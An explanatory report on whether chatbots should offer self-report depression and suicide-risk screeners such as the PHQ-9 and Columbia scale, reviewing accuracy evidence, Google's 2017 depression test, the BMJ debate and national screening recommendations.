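# Should chatbots offer self-report screening questionnaires for depression and suicide risk?

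## Screening questionnaires and the ways a chatbot can use one

A screening questionnaire, or screener, is a short set of questions with fixed wording and scoring that identifies people who may have a condition but does not diagnose them. The best known for depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9, which clinics give to patients and websites offer to anyone as a "depression test". Chatbots are a newer way to take the same questionnaire. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

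When a user types only "I think I might be depressed", the right reply depends partly on who runs the chatbot. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is not connected to a clinical service, so nobody but the user is likely to act on what it writes. A service chatbot, run by or for a health service, passes results to staff who can phone the user. Either kind of chatbot could answer the message in any of six ways.

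### Six possible replies

A chatbot can point the user to a screener by telling them it exists and linking to it. The user fills in the form on somebody else's page, and the chatbot may never learn the score.

Administering a questionnaire means asking its questions in the chat and adding up the answers. The chatbot can use the original wording or stay close to it. Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9*, studied a mental-health chatbot called Tess that gave the questionnaire through text messages. Tess explained the answer scale and rephrased the explanation until the user confirmed that it made sense. It then asked the nine questions one at a time, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 3. Of the 3,902 people who agreed to take part, 3,895 finished without an error.

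Language models allow a looser version, in free conversation. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a custom ChatGPT around the seven-item Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen. The chatbot asked scripted questions, but people answered in their own words. On self-blame, for example, it asked whether they had become more self-critical, whether they blamed themselves for their shortcomings, and whether they worried that bad events were their fault. The model then matched their answers to one of four statements, scored from 0 to 3. HopeBot, the voice chatbot in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), uses the PHQ-9 itself but clarifies the questions during the conversation.

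A chatbot can also skip the questions and infer a score from ordinary conversation. This is attractive because the user has to do nothing, but the results so far are poor. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT conversations of 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. About a quarter were high scorers, with 10 or more. Given one high scorer and one person from the rest, the best classifier would have identified the high scorer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 34% of the people it flagged were high scorers.

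Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, varied the rater instead. The study combined eleven open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, each of which rated the same 189 interviews. Two raters drawn at random from the reasonably accurate ones gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of people on average. Swapping the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Resetting each rater's threshold against 40 people with known scores halved the disagreement, to about one person in five. These raters had whole interviews to read, far more than the six words supplied by the user in the example.

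Two kinds of reply don't involve a score. Plain referral is advice to contact a clinician, a service or a helpline. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave such advice in about one in six health and mental-health exchanges, and hardly more often to people with high PHQ-8 scores (16.9%) than to others (16.0%). Another language model produced the labels behind these figures, and the researchers had not validated them. Supportive conversation means listening, asking open questions and talking through next steps. High scorers held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when few human services are open, compared with 9.7% for the others.

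A chatbot can easily combine these replies, for example by listening for a while, then linking to a questionnaire and naming a helpline in the same message. Any reply that produces a score also requires a decision about feedback, meaning whether to tell the user the result and what advice to give with it.

### From nine answers to a severity band

The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms by which the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, defined major depression. For each symptom the person reports how often it has been a problem over the past two weeks. Its developers' manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, assigns 0 points to "not at all", 1 to "several days", 2 to "more than half the days" and 3 to "nearly every day". Suppose the user fills in the form like this:

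| Item | Symptom, in brief | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little interest or pleasure | Several days | 1 |
| 2 | Feeling down or hopeless | More than half the days | 2 |
| 3 | Sleeping badly or too much | Nearly every day | 3 |
| 4 | Tiredness | More than half the days | 2 |
| 5 | Poor appetite or overeating | Several days | 1 |
| 6 | Feeling like a failure | Several days | 1 |
| 7 | Trouble concentrating | Several days | 1 |
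| 8 | Slowed down or restless | Not at all | 0 |
| 9 | Thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm | Several days | 1 |
| | **Total** | | **12** |

Total scores range from 0 to 27. A score of 0 to 4 is minimal, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe, so this user's score is moderate. A score of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. The manual describes a score of 10 as a yellow flag and 15 as a red one. An extra question about how difficult the problems have made daily life is not scored.

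In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) explain that they chose cut-points of 5, 10, 15 and 20 because clinicians could remember them, and because other cut-points made no noticeable difference to how the scores tracked patients' functioning.

### Four jobs that need different evidence

Screening only identifies who deserves a closer look, and a clinician using the same nine answers to diagnose the disorder can come away with a different impression. The manual's rule for a provisional finding of major depression requires five symptoms on at least "more than half the days", one of which must be low mood or loss of interest; item 9 counts if it is present at all. The invented user has four qualifying symptoms (low mood, bad sleep, tiredness and item 9), so their score of 12 is a positive screen but doesn't meet the rule. If their answer on concentration moved from "several days"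 to "more than half the days", they would meet it with a score of 13. Even then, a clinician would have to rule out normal bereavement, a history of mania, and a physical illness or drug that could explain the symptoms.

Clinicians also repeat the PHQ-9 to track symptoms during treatment, but small changes in score may be measurement error. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025), an analysis of a German randomised trial called DISCOVER, counted people as worse only if their score had risen by at least 4.4 points. This threshold comes from the standard deviation of scores in the sample (4) and the questionnaire's test-retest reliability (0.84): 1.96 × 4 × √2 × √(1 − 0.84) ≈ 4.4. By that standard, a drop from 12 to 9 takes a user below the screening line but is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

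Judging immediate danger is a separate task. Item 9 combines thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm and leaves out plans and intent. The developers' manual reserves the final judgement of risk for a clinical interview, and the University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* page calls for further assessment by a competent person after any yes. Health services do include this step. Sattler and McGovern (2024), in *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, reviewed 1,683 records in which a patient had answered yes to item 9, from 33 Californian clinic sites. The clinicians' responses included a suicide risk assessment, a call from a triage nurse and a referral to a psychiatrist. A website has fewer options. The website in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* showed urgent advice and emergency contacts only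 to people who scored 2 or 3 on item 9, so the invented user, who scored 1, would not have seen them.

### The Columbia scale in outline

The follow-up tool in those Californian clinics was the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. Its short screening version has up to six yes-or-no questions, moving from passive thoughts towards action. In the current form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, the first two questions ask everyone whether they have wished to be dead or not to wake up, and whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. Only people who answer yes to the second are asked the next three, which are whether they have thought about how, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan. The last question asks everyone whether they have ever done anything, or prepared to do anything,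 to end their life, with a follow-up on whether this was in the past three months.

The answers sort people into low, moderate or high risk. In one published version, from *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, people are at high risk if they report suicidal intention, a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months, and at moderate risk if they report thinking about a method or earlier behaviour. Other users set different cutoffs. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, found that studies usually counted any recent suicidal thought as positive, but one excluded the passive wish to be dead.

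The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which owns the scale, expects this kind of variation. In *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, it writes that anyone can ask the questions without mental-health training, and it advises each organisation to set its own thresholds for what happens next. Asking the questions is therefore the easier part for a chatbot, but someone still has to write the follow-up procedure and staff it.

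### How to tell whether a screener is right

Researchers check a screener against a reference interview, a structured diagnostic conversation with someone who does not know the score. Kroenke and colleagues did this with 580 American primary care patients, whom a mental-health professional telephoned within 48 hours of their filling in the form. At a cut-off of 10 the results were:

| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
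|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the screener flags, was 36/41, or 88%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the screener clears, was 472/539, also 88%. A user with a positive result would want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it was 36/103, or 35%. The other 67 patients who screened positive did not have major depression, although 34 of them had a milder depressive disorder.

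Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, even when the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 88% and 300 of 1,000 people have major depression, the questionnaire correctly flags 264 people and wrongly flags 84, so 76% of positives are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 have it, the questionnaire flags about 18 people correctly and 118 wrongly, so only 13% of positives are correct. People who bring up depression unprompted are presumably more likely to have it than patients in a doctor's waiting room, but for chatbot users that is a guess until somebody interviews them.

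### Validated for whom, in which words, by what route

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's reference work, treats validity as evidence for a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a particular use. It therefore considers the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Calling a questionnaire "validated" has the same problem, because it makes validity sound like a permanent property of the questionnaire.

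The first reason is the population being screened. At a cut-off of 9, the PHQ-9 detected 95% of the cases of major depression in the American study above. Jin and colleagues gave the Chinese version to 115 people at a university counselling centre in Zhengzhou, where the same cut-off detected 7 of the 28 people with a depression diagnosis, or 25%. The comparison is unfair because the researchers had excluded severe cases for safety, the sample was small, and a duty psychiatrist's diagnosis was used instead of a research interview. But people who use a chatbot may differ from American clinic patients as much as the Zhengzhou group did.

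The wording of the questions also matters. According to the PHQ manual, researchers have checked few of the questionnaire's many translations against an independent psychiatric interview. A chatbot that rephrases the items in effect creates another translation. When Jin and colleagues turned the Beck questions into conversation, the best cut-off in their sample was 3, rather than the 4 used for the printed questionnaire.

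The mode of a questionnaire, whether paper, screen, telephone or chat, may also affect its scores. *A meta-analytic review of measurement equivalence study findings*, which compares paper and electronic versions of two general health surveys, starts from the premise that scores can't be assumed to stay equal after a change of mode. A change of mode can also bring other changes with it. *The Columbia-suicide severity rating scale*, a Mexican study of the C-SSRS, describes how researchers turned a face-to-face interview into an online form in Spanish. They cut twelve items to six and removed the branching, so that everyone answered every question. They then had to test the new version again.

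It also matters how a questionnaire is tested. Dosovitsky and colleagues reported good internal consistency for the Tess version of the PHQ-9 (Cronbach's alpha of 0.896), meaning that people who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others. They did not compare the scores with interviews, so the alpha cannot show whether Tess flagged the right people. Among the inferring studies, Lin found that language-model raters were just as consistent (median alpha of 0.91), but that consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy across raters.

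### The argument for offering a screener

Supporters of online screening say that a score helps people recognise their symptoms, seek a proper diagnosis and get treatment sooner. Critics say it may frighten people, label them wrongly or send them for treatment they do not need. The case for a chatbot that answers "I think I might be depressed" with a screener depends on five premises. Each must be supported on its own, and a premise may hold for a service chatbot but not for a general-purpose assistant.

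1. People who fill in a screener alone and online give answers accurate enough to show who needs a closer look.
2. The answers stay about as accurate when a chatbot asks the questions.
3. Users who receive a score go on to seek and get more help than they would after a plain referral or a supportive conversation.
4. The questions and the score do little harm, whether through distress, false alarm, false reassurance or needless treatment.
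5. Whoever runs the chatbot has the right to use the questionnaire and handle the answers, and can follow up a result that calls for action.

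## When an online offer counts as screening

Health authorities hold screening to a stricter standard than ordinary care because screening programmes approach people who haven't asked for help. The British and Canadian bodies that judge these programmes both advise against screening adults for depression. Their advice counts against a chatbot that offers the PHQ-9 if that offer is screening. Otherwise, their advice may not apply, but neither does the American recommendation in favour of screening.

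Whether an online offer counts as screening probably differs between three cases. A search engine might show the PHQ-9 to people who look up depression. A chatbot might offer it to someone who asks "am I depressed?", or to someone who has complained only of poor sleep. Google tried the first in 2017, and doctors' arguments about it also apply to chatbots.

### Google's depression test

In August 2017 Google and the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a US charity, added the PHQ-9 to Google's American search results. People who searched for "clinical depression" already saw a panel describing the condition and its treatments. On a phone, the panel now included the option "check if you're clinically depressed", which opened the questionnaire. NAMI explained the change in a guest post on Google's blog, *Learning more about clinical depression with the PHQ-9 questionnaire*.

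NAMI reasoned that only about half of people with depression get treatment, and that people with symptoms wait six to eight years for it on average. It thought a score might help them realize they needed to see a professional and give them something to discuss with a doctor. NAMI added that the PHQ-9 should not be the only tool for a diagnosis. The button undercut this caveat by inviting people to check whether they were clinically depressed, which a screener can't determine.

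People with higher scores also got links to NAMI's materials and telephone helplines, according to Medical Xpress' *Should Google offer an online screening test for depression?* (2017). Google promised not to store the answers or link them to a user's other data. It also promised not to use them to target depression-related advertising, according to SBS's *Google depression self-check tool may harm*.

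It is unclear whether the feature still runs. Google's old blog post announcing it was still online in June 2026, but that doesn't show that the button still appears in search results.

### The debate in the BMJ

Three weeks after the launch, the medical journal *The BMJ* published a debate on whether Google should offer the test. Ken Duckworth, an American psychiatrist, argued that it should. He said its users would already be looking for information, and a questionnaire that doctors use could help them recognise a problem and talk about it with a professional. He denied that the feature was a universal screening programme or a replacement for screening in clinics.

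Simon Gilbody, a professor of psychological medicine at the University of York, expected Google's feature to do no good and possibly some harm. He argued that false positives were likely, and that some people with high scores would have a different problem, such as post-traumatic stress disorder. His objection about false positives is weaker against Google's feature than against screening everyone, because people who look up depression are probably more likely to have it. His point about other disorders applies equally to both, because nine questions about depressive symptoms can't establish what is causing them.

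Gilbody also wrote that much of what screening picks up is distress that would pass without treatment. Later evidence gives this some support. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), a review of recent research, cites studies in which only 10 to 12% of people with milder, "subthreshold" symptoms developed a more severe depressive disorder, though they were still about three times as likely to do so as people without symptoms. Self-selection doesn't prevent this problem, and may make it worse if people tend to search for "am I depressed?" on their worst days.

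He next objected that treatment is scarce. He argued that health systems should start screening only when they can meet the demand it creates, and that most can't do so for depression. He expected screening to increase antidepressant prescriptions, which were already rising. Duckworth held that a score can't lead to treatment until a professional has made a diagnosis. This gives some protection against needless treatment, but it doesn't shorten the queue to see the professional. If NAMI's figures on delay are right, though, some of the people joining that queue should have been in it years earlier.

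Gilbody's remaining worry was commercial. The drug company Pfizer had funded the development of the PHQ-9, and in a statement for the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2017) he warned that companies might use screening data to market antidepressants. Google promised privacy, which would resolve the concern about data if Google kept its promises. Pfizer's funding is a reason to test the questionnaire independently, but it isn't evidence that the questions are inaccurate.

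In *Online screening for depression*, a physician's response to the debate, Yang (2017) distinguished whether the PHQ-9 is a suitable screening tool from whether the public should trust Google to administer it. The distinction is useful for chatbots because a developer can choose a good questionnaire and still be the wrong organisation to give it.

David Gilbert, who has used mental-health services, argues in *Patient Commentary* (2017) that the PHQ-9 treats distress as an illness from the outset. He writes that he wanted a diagnosis because it made his suffering seem real and perhaps fixable, but hated being given one because it left out his wider unhappiness. He asks how much room Google's approach would leave for other ways of making sense of distress. A chatbot has an advantage here over a search page, since it can ask what has been happening in someone's life before, after or instead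 of the nine questions.

Much of the dispute is about whether Google was screening. Gilbody applied the rules for screening programmes and complained that Google had bypassed the "usual checks and balances". Duckworth thought those rules were not meant for what Google was doing.

### What national bodies recommend

In June 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) gave depression screening for all adults a B grade because it was moderately certain of a moderate net benefit. An A or B grade means most American insurers must cover the service without charging the patient. The task force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk.

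The USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) draws on 17 trials of depression screening with 18,437 participants. About six months later, the odds of being depressed were 40% lower in the screening groups (odds ratio 0.60, from eight of the trials), although average symptom severity showed no clear benefit. Only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened comparison group. In the other 13, everyone filled in a questionnaire, but only the intervention group's clinicians saw the results. Most programmes also included other help with managing depression, so the trials can't show how much of the benefit came from the questionnaire. The task force lists this as a gap in the evidence.

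Canada's equivalent body, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, came to the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Its guideline, Lang, Gray and LeBlanc's *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (2025), strongly recommends against giving all adults a questionnaire with a cut-off score. The task force counted only trials that isolated the effect of screening. It found three, one each with American heart patients, British patients who had osteoarthritis symptoms, and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. They showed little or no benefit, or gave very uncertain results.

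The trial with heart patients is the most informative because it separated screening from treatment. Researchers assigned 1,500 people to one of three groups. One group received screening, a message to their clinician and organised treatment if they screened positive, another received only the screening and the message, and the third received usual care. Over 18 months the groups averaged 343, 351 and 339 depression-free days, a negligible difference. Even the organised treatment made no visible difference across the whole group, perhaps because most people in it weren't depressed at the start.

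The two task forces also treat costs differently: the USPSTF leaves the cost of a service out of its assessment, whereas the Canadian task force gave weight to the strain on scarce services. It estimated that giving the PHQ-9 to 100 patients would flag 22, of whom 13 would not have depression. It made a strong recommendation despite rating the evidence very low in certainty, because screening was certain to use resources for an uncertain benefit.

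The UK National Screening Committee advised against depression screening in 2014 and again in 2020. Its current recommendation page, the UK National Screening Committee's *Depression*, gives four reasons:

- The test would wrongly identify many people as depressed.
- Screening might not reduce the harm that depression does.
- Nobody knows whether treating milder depression prevents more severe depression later.
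- It is unclear how well the UK identifies and manages depression at present.

The 2026 review found only three relevant studies published since August 2019, among them the trial with heart patients. The largest, from Taiwan, compared almost five million adults who had answered two screening questions at a health check with an equal number who had not. The screened group started treatment for depression at a 63% higher rate and had a 7% lower risk of psychiatric hospitalisation, but suicide was no less common. The study was observational, so people who attended health checks may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

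The UK National Screening Committee then asked for comments on a proposal to stop reviewing screening for depression in adults until important new evidence appears (*UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults*, 2026). The consultation closed on 3 August 2026. The proposal would leave the committee's advice against screening in place.

None of the three positions looks likely to change soon. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) says that in March 2025 the Public Health Agency of Canada announced a pause in the task force's work, though finished guidelines still went to publication. In the United States, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members to the 16-seat USPSTF in September 2026, after a run of cancelled meetings, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health*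 (2026). In November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. It discussed a draft on perinatal depression, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), but did not take up the 2023 advice on adults in general.

### Requested and unprompted offers

All this advice concerns people who have not reported a problem. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)*, a summary for clinicians, defines screening as a provider routinely giving a questionnaire to every adult who is not already reporting symptoms of depression, then using a cut-off score to decide what happens next. The guideline excludes people who seek services because of depressive symptoms. The USPSTF likewise limits its recommendation to adults without a diagnosed mental disorder or recognisable signs of depression.

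Someone who asks a chatbot "am I depressed?" is therefore mostly outside these recommendations, because they raised the subject themselves, presumably for a reason. A doctor asked the same question would be assessing a patient with a possible problem, and might well use the same questionnaire. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends the PHQ-9 as one of several tools for assessing people for depression, although the UK committee rejects it for screening the population.

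Neither the Canadian and British advice against screening nor the American B grade in favor of it is evidence about questionnaires that users request, so offering those questionnaires needs separate evidence that it helps.

Google's offer is harder to classify. Someone who searches for "clinical depression" may be worried about themselves, but they may also be a student writing an essay or the parent of a depressed teenager. Google showed all of them the same button, as a screening programme would, but they saw it only because they had looked up the subject, and they could ignore it. The people who tapped it were probably more like those who ask a chatbot about themselves than like patients in a waiting room. Duckworth was right that this was not universal screening, but Google was still offering the questionnaire to people who had reported no symptoms.

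The user with poor sleep has reported one of the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9 but has not suggested that they are depressed. There is a good argument for raising the possibility. According to the British review, depression is especially hard to diagnose when patients come with physical or vague complaints, and an alert clinician would want to know about this patient's mood. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* explains that NICE advises clinicians to stay alert to depression, particularly in people who have had it before or have a chronic illness that limits them. Looking for a condition in people when there is some reason to suspect it is called case-finding, as distinct from screening the whole population.

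But a chatbot that offered the PHQ-9 whenever anyone mentioned poor sleep would in effect be screening, because it would reach many people who had never thought of themselves as depressed. Suppose that 1% of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week mentioned poor sleep, and that all of them filled in the form. At the Canadian rates, about 390,000 people a week would screen positive without having depression. The true figure would differ because poor sleepers are more often depressed than average and many would decline the questionnaire.

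A chatbot could instead ask about people's well-being and look further when there is a reason to, as the Canadian task force asks clinicians to do. It might ask the user who sleeps poorly how their mood has been. If they say they have felt hopeless for weeks, the chatbot could offer a questionnaire in response to that. If they say a new baby is keeping them awake, it could talk about sleep.

### Who follows up

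Even the USPSTF, which favours screening, attaches a condition to it. In 2009 it recommended screening when "staff-assisted depression care supports" were in place, according to Avalere Health's *USPSTF to Update Its Recommendation on Screening for Depression in Adults*. In 2023 it asked for adequate systems and clinical staff. A clinician must assess everyone who screens positive to confirm the diagnosis, judge its severity and look for other conditions. The service must then treat or refer those who need care. The task force warns that poor follow-up can lead to failed treatment or harm.

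A service chatbot can meet this condition if its staff have time to act on the results. A general-purpose assistant can explain a score, name local services and help the user write to a doctor, but it can't meet the condition because it can't ensure that anyone assesses the user. A helpline number is not a referral in the task force's sense. Clinics often fail to meet the condition too. The USPSTF reports that only 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset.

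How much this failure matters depends on who raised the subject. When the chatbot brings up depression unprompted, whoever runs it has created the demand for care, and Gilbody's rule that the care should already exist seems fair. A user who asks for a questionnaire is already worried and already has limited access to care. Refusing the request because the chatbot isn't linked to a clinic would not improve that access. The decision for this user should depend on whether a score would make them more likely to find help than advice alone would.

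The condition is harder to relax for suicide risk. The USPSTF found only one trial of suicide screening, with 443 patients who had already screened positive for depression. It lasted two weeks and showed no significant difference in suicidal thoughts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs nevertheless recommends suicide screening for all veterans, but it runs its own hospitals and clinics. A developer who uses the PHQ-9 to ask about depression also asks about suicidal thoughts, because item 9 covers them. The PHQ-8 omits that item, so it does not detect suicidal thoughts.

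A developer also cannot assume that any online help is better than none. The USPSTF describes a trial with 18,882 adults whose answers to item 9 suggested a raised risk of suicide. Offering care management made no difference to the rate of suicide attempts compared with usual care. A low-intensity online programme that taught coping skills was associated with a 29% higher rate (uncertainty range 2% to 64%). A chatbot that responded to a positive item 9 with coping exercises would be offering something similar, so its developer would need a trial to show that the exercises were safe.

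## How accurate depression questionnaires are online

The argument for offering a screener first assumes that people who fill one in alone and online answer accurately enough to show who needs a closer look. Researchers have compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews in tens of thousands of people, mostly in clinics and hospitals. Far fewer researchers have interviewed people who answered on a website.

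### Results from clinics

The largest analysis, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), pooled the raw data of 100 studies covering 44,503 adults. About 10% of them had major depression according to an interview held within two weeks of the questionnaire.

Raw data matter because researchers often publish results only for the cut-offs that worked best. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019), from an earlier round of the same project, describes a conventional meta-analysis in which sensitivity sometimes rose as the cut-off rose. That can't happen within one group of people, because a higher cut-off can't flag more of them. Negeri and colleagues had everyone's scores, so they could include every study at every cut-off.

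They kept three kinds of reference interview apart. In a semi-structured interview, a trained clinician can rephrase questions and probe the answers. A fully structured interview is a script that someone without clinical training can read out. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview, or MINI, is a short script whose designers meant it to be overinclusive. At a cut-off of 10 the PHQ-9 performed as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

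| Reference interview | Studies | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured | 47 | 11,234 | 85% (79–89) | 85% (82–87) |
| Fully structured | 20 | 17,167 | 64% (53–74) | 88% (83–92) |
| MINI | 33 | 16,102 | 74% (67–79) | 89% (86–91) |

Negeri and colleagues treat the result from semi-structured interviews as the main one because those interviews come closest to a real diagnosis. They attribute the lower sensitivities to the scripted interviews, which wrongly classify some people as depressed. A low PHQ-9 score for one of these people then looks like a missed case. This explanation is reasonable, but the usual figure of 85% is still the most favourable of the three.

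Specificity was slightly higher in people aged 60 or over (by a median of 5 percentage points across cut-offs) and in men (by 3), so young women get somewhat more false alarms than older men. Sensitivity did not vary with age or sex, and the researchers saw no need for separate cut-offs. Specificity was also higher, at 89%, among people who were not already diagnosed or in treatment, the group screening is meant for.

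These results are hard to apply to chatbots mainly because of who took part. Only two of the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews recruited people outside medical care, and those two had 567 participants between them. The analysis also excluded people recruited because they had known symptoms of depression. Someone who types "I think I might be depressed" is more like the people excluded than those included.

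### What the figures mean for 1,000 people

Suppose that 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9 and 100 of them have major depression. With a sensitivity of 85%, the questionnaire flags 85 of the 100 and misses 15. With a specificity of 85%, it wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. That makes 220 positive results, of which 85, or 39%, are right. The table repeats the sum for other groups, with rounded numbers:

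| Share with major depression | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correctly cleared | Positives that are right | Low scorers with major depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 | 143 | 7 | 807 | 23% | 1% |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 15 | 765 | 39% | 2% |
| 25% | 213 | 113 | 37 | 637 | 65% | 6% |
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 75 | 425 | 85% | 15% |

If specificity is 89% instead, false alarms in the 10% row fall from 135 to 99, but still only 46% of positive results are correct.

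### Why counting high scores exaggerates depression

The same arithmetic makes the share of people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 a poor estimate of how many are depressed. At 85% sensitivity and specificity, the questionnaire flags 15% of a group in which nobody has major depression. The share flagged rises by only 0.7 percentage points for each additional point of true prevalence.

Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, compared the PHQ-9 with semi-structured interviews in 44 studies with 9,242 participants. The PHQ-9 flagged 24.6% of people, whereas the interviews found major depression in 12.1%. The overestimate was largest where depression was rare. The PHQ-9 figure was on average 3.8 times the interview figure in studies with a true prevalence under 10%, but 1.3 times in those with a prevalence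 of 20% or more.

A higher cut-off doesn't fix this. A cut-off of 14 gave about the right prevalence on average, but in individual studies it was off by a mean of 4.8 percentage points, in either direction. For a new study, Levis and colleagues would expect the estimate to be anywhere from 14 points too low to 15 points too high. Part of the problem is that the score doesn't account for physical illness or how much the symptoms disrupt daily life.

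A company that runs a chatbot could easily make the mistake of counting every user in its own data who reaches a questionnaire's cutoff as depressed. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues studied scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, but that doesn't mean a quarter of them were depressed. Levis and colleagues compare this mistake to counting every woman with a positive mammogram as a case of breast cancer.

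### Which row fits people who ask a chatbot

The 5% row roughly fits the general public. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* reports a national survey of 4,483 German adults, 3.9% of whom had a current major depressive syndrome according to a structured interview. A chatbot that offered the PHQ-9 to all its users would therefore be wrong about most of the people it flagged. The 10% row may fit people who mention poor sleep.

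People who ask whether they are depressed presumably belong further down the table. High scores are common among people who volunteer for online questionnaires. *Depression Screening Positivity, Treatment-Seeking Intention, and Willingness to Take Antidepressants* reports that 65% of 1,053 self-selected Korean adults screened positive. *Validation of the Brazilian Portuguese version of the Quick Inventory* reports that 49% of 8,825 people in a Brazilian online survey scored above the PHQ-9 cut-off.

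If the 85% figures held for the Brazilian group, about 49% would have had major depression, because at that level the false alarms and missed cases cancel out. But the figures may well not hold, because people who volunteer for such a survey without having major depression are probably more distressed than the average patient in a waiting room, and so more likely to reach a score of 10.

In the German trial behind *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, 37% of the people who screened positive online and were interviewed did not have major depression. That is the share expected from the 85% figures at a prevalence of about 23%. The trial was advertised as a study of stress and well-being, and people looking for a depression test may be more likely to be depressed than its participants.

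The 25% row is therefore a sensible guess for people who ask, and the 50% row is the optimistic case for how often positive results are right. In both rows, a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Paper forms and digital forms

People who answer on a screen instead of on paper might admit more because nobody is watching, or they might pay less attention. *Validation of online psychometric instruments for common mental health disorders* (van Ballegooijen, Riper and colleagues, 2016) reviews 56 studies of 62 online questionnaires. According to the review, scores on the paper and online versions correlate strongly, but average scores may differ.

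Online and paper scores can correlate perfectly and still put people on different sides of a cut-off. If everyone scored two points lower online, for example, anyone who scored 10 or 11 on paper would fall below a cut-off of 10.

Average scores on two older depression questionnaires did not differ between paper and screen in any of the studies that compared them. Two studies tested the CES-D (the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale) and four tested the self-rated Montgomery–Åsberg scale. Results for the Beck Depression Inventory-II were mixed, and in one Swedish study people scored lower online on its question about suicidal thoughts.

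The review has little evidence on the PHQ-9 itself, since the only version in its tables is in British Sign Language for deaf people. Its search ended in January 2014, and none of the studies reported that people had answered on a phone, as many chatbot users now would.

In more recent evidence from Argentina, *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* found that the items were related to one another in the same way across administration formats, sexes and age groups. This makes it less likely that the format distorts the score, though it doesn't show that the score correctly identifies people with depression.

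### Online answers checked against interviews

*The Current State and Validity of Digital Assessment Tools for Psychiatry* (Martin-Key, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 28 studies that compared digital questionnaires with a psychiatrist's assessment or a diagnostic interview. Sensitivity ranged from 32% to 100% and specificity from 37% to 100%, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias. The ranges are wide partly because the tools covered conditions from depression to eating disorders, so they are not estimates for depression alone.

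There is also less evidence than the count of 28 suggests, because three of the papers used the same group of 502 Dutch adults, only 157 of whom were interviewed. Donker, van Straten and colleagues recruited the group for *A Brief Web-Based Screening Questionnaire for Common Mental Disorders* (2009), which tested a short questionnaire for several disorders at once against telephone interviews.

Established depression questionnaires have done fairly well online. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. For the online CES-D, this was 84% to 90% in the studies reviewed by van Ballegooijen and colleagues. For the PHQ-9, it was 90% in the clinic studies that used semi-structured interviews. These figures come from different questionnaires and different people, but they don't suggest that answering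 online greatly reduces accuracy.

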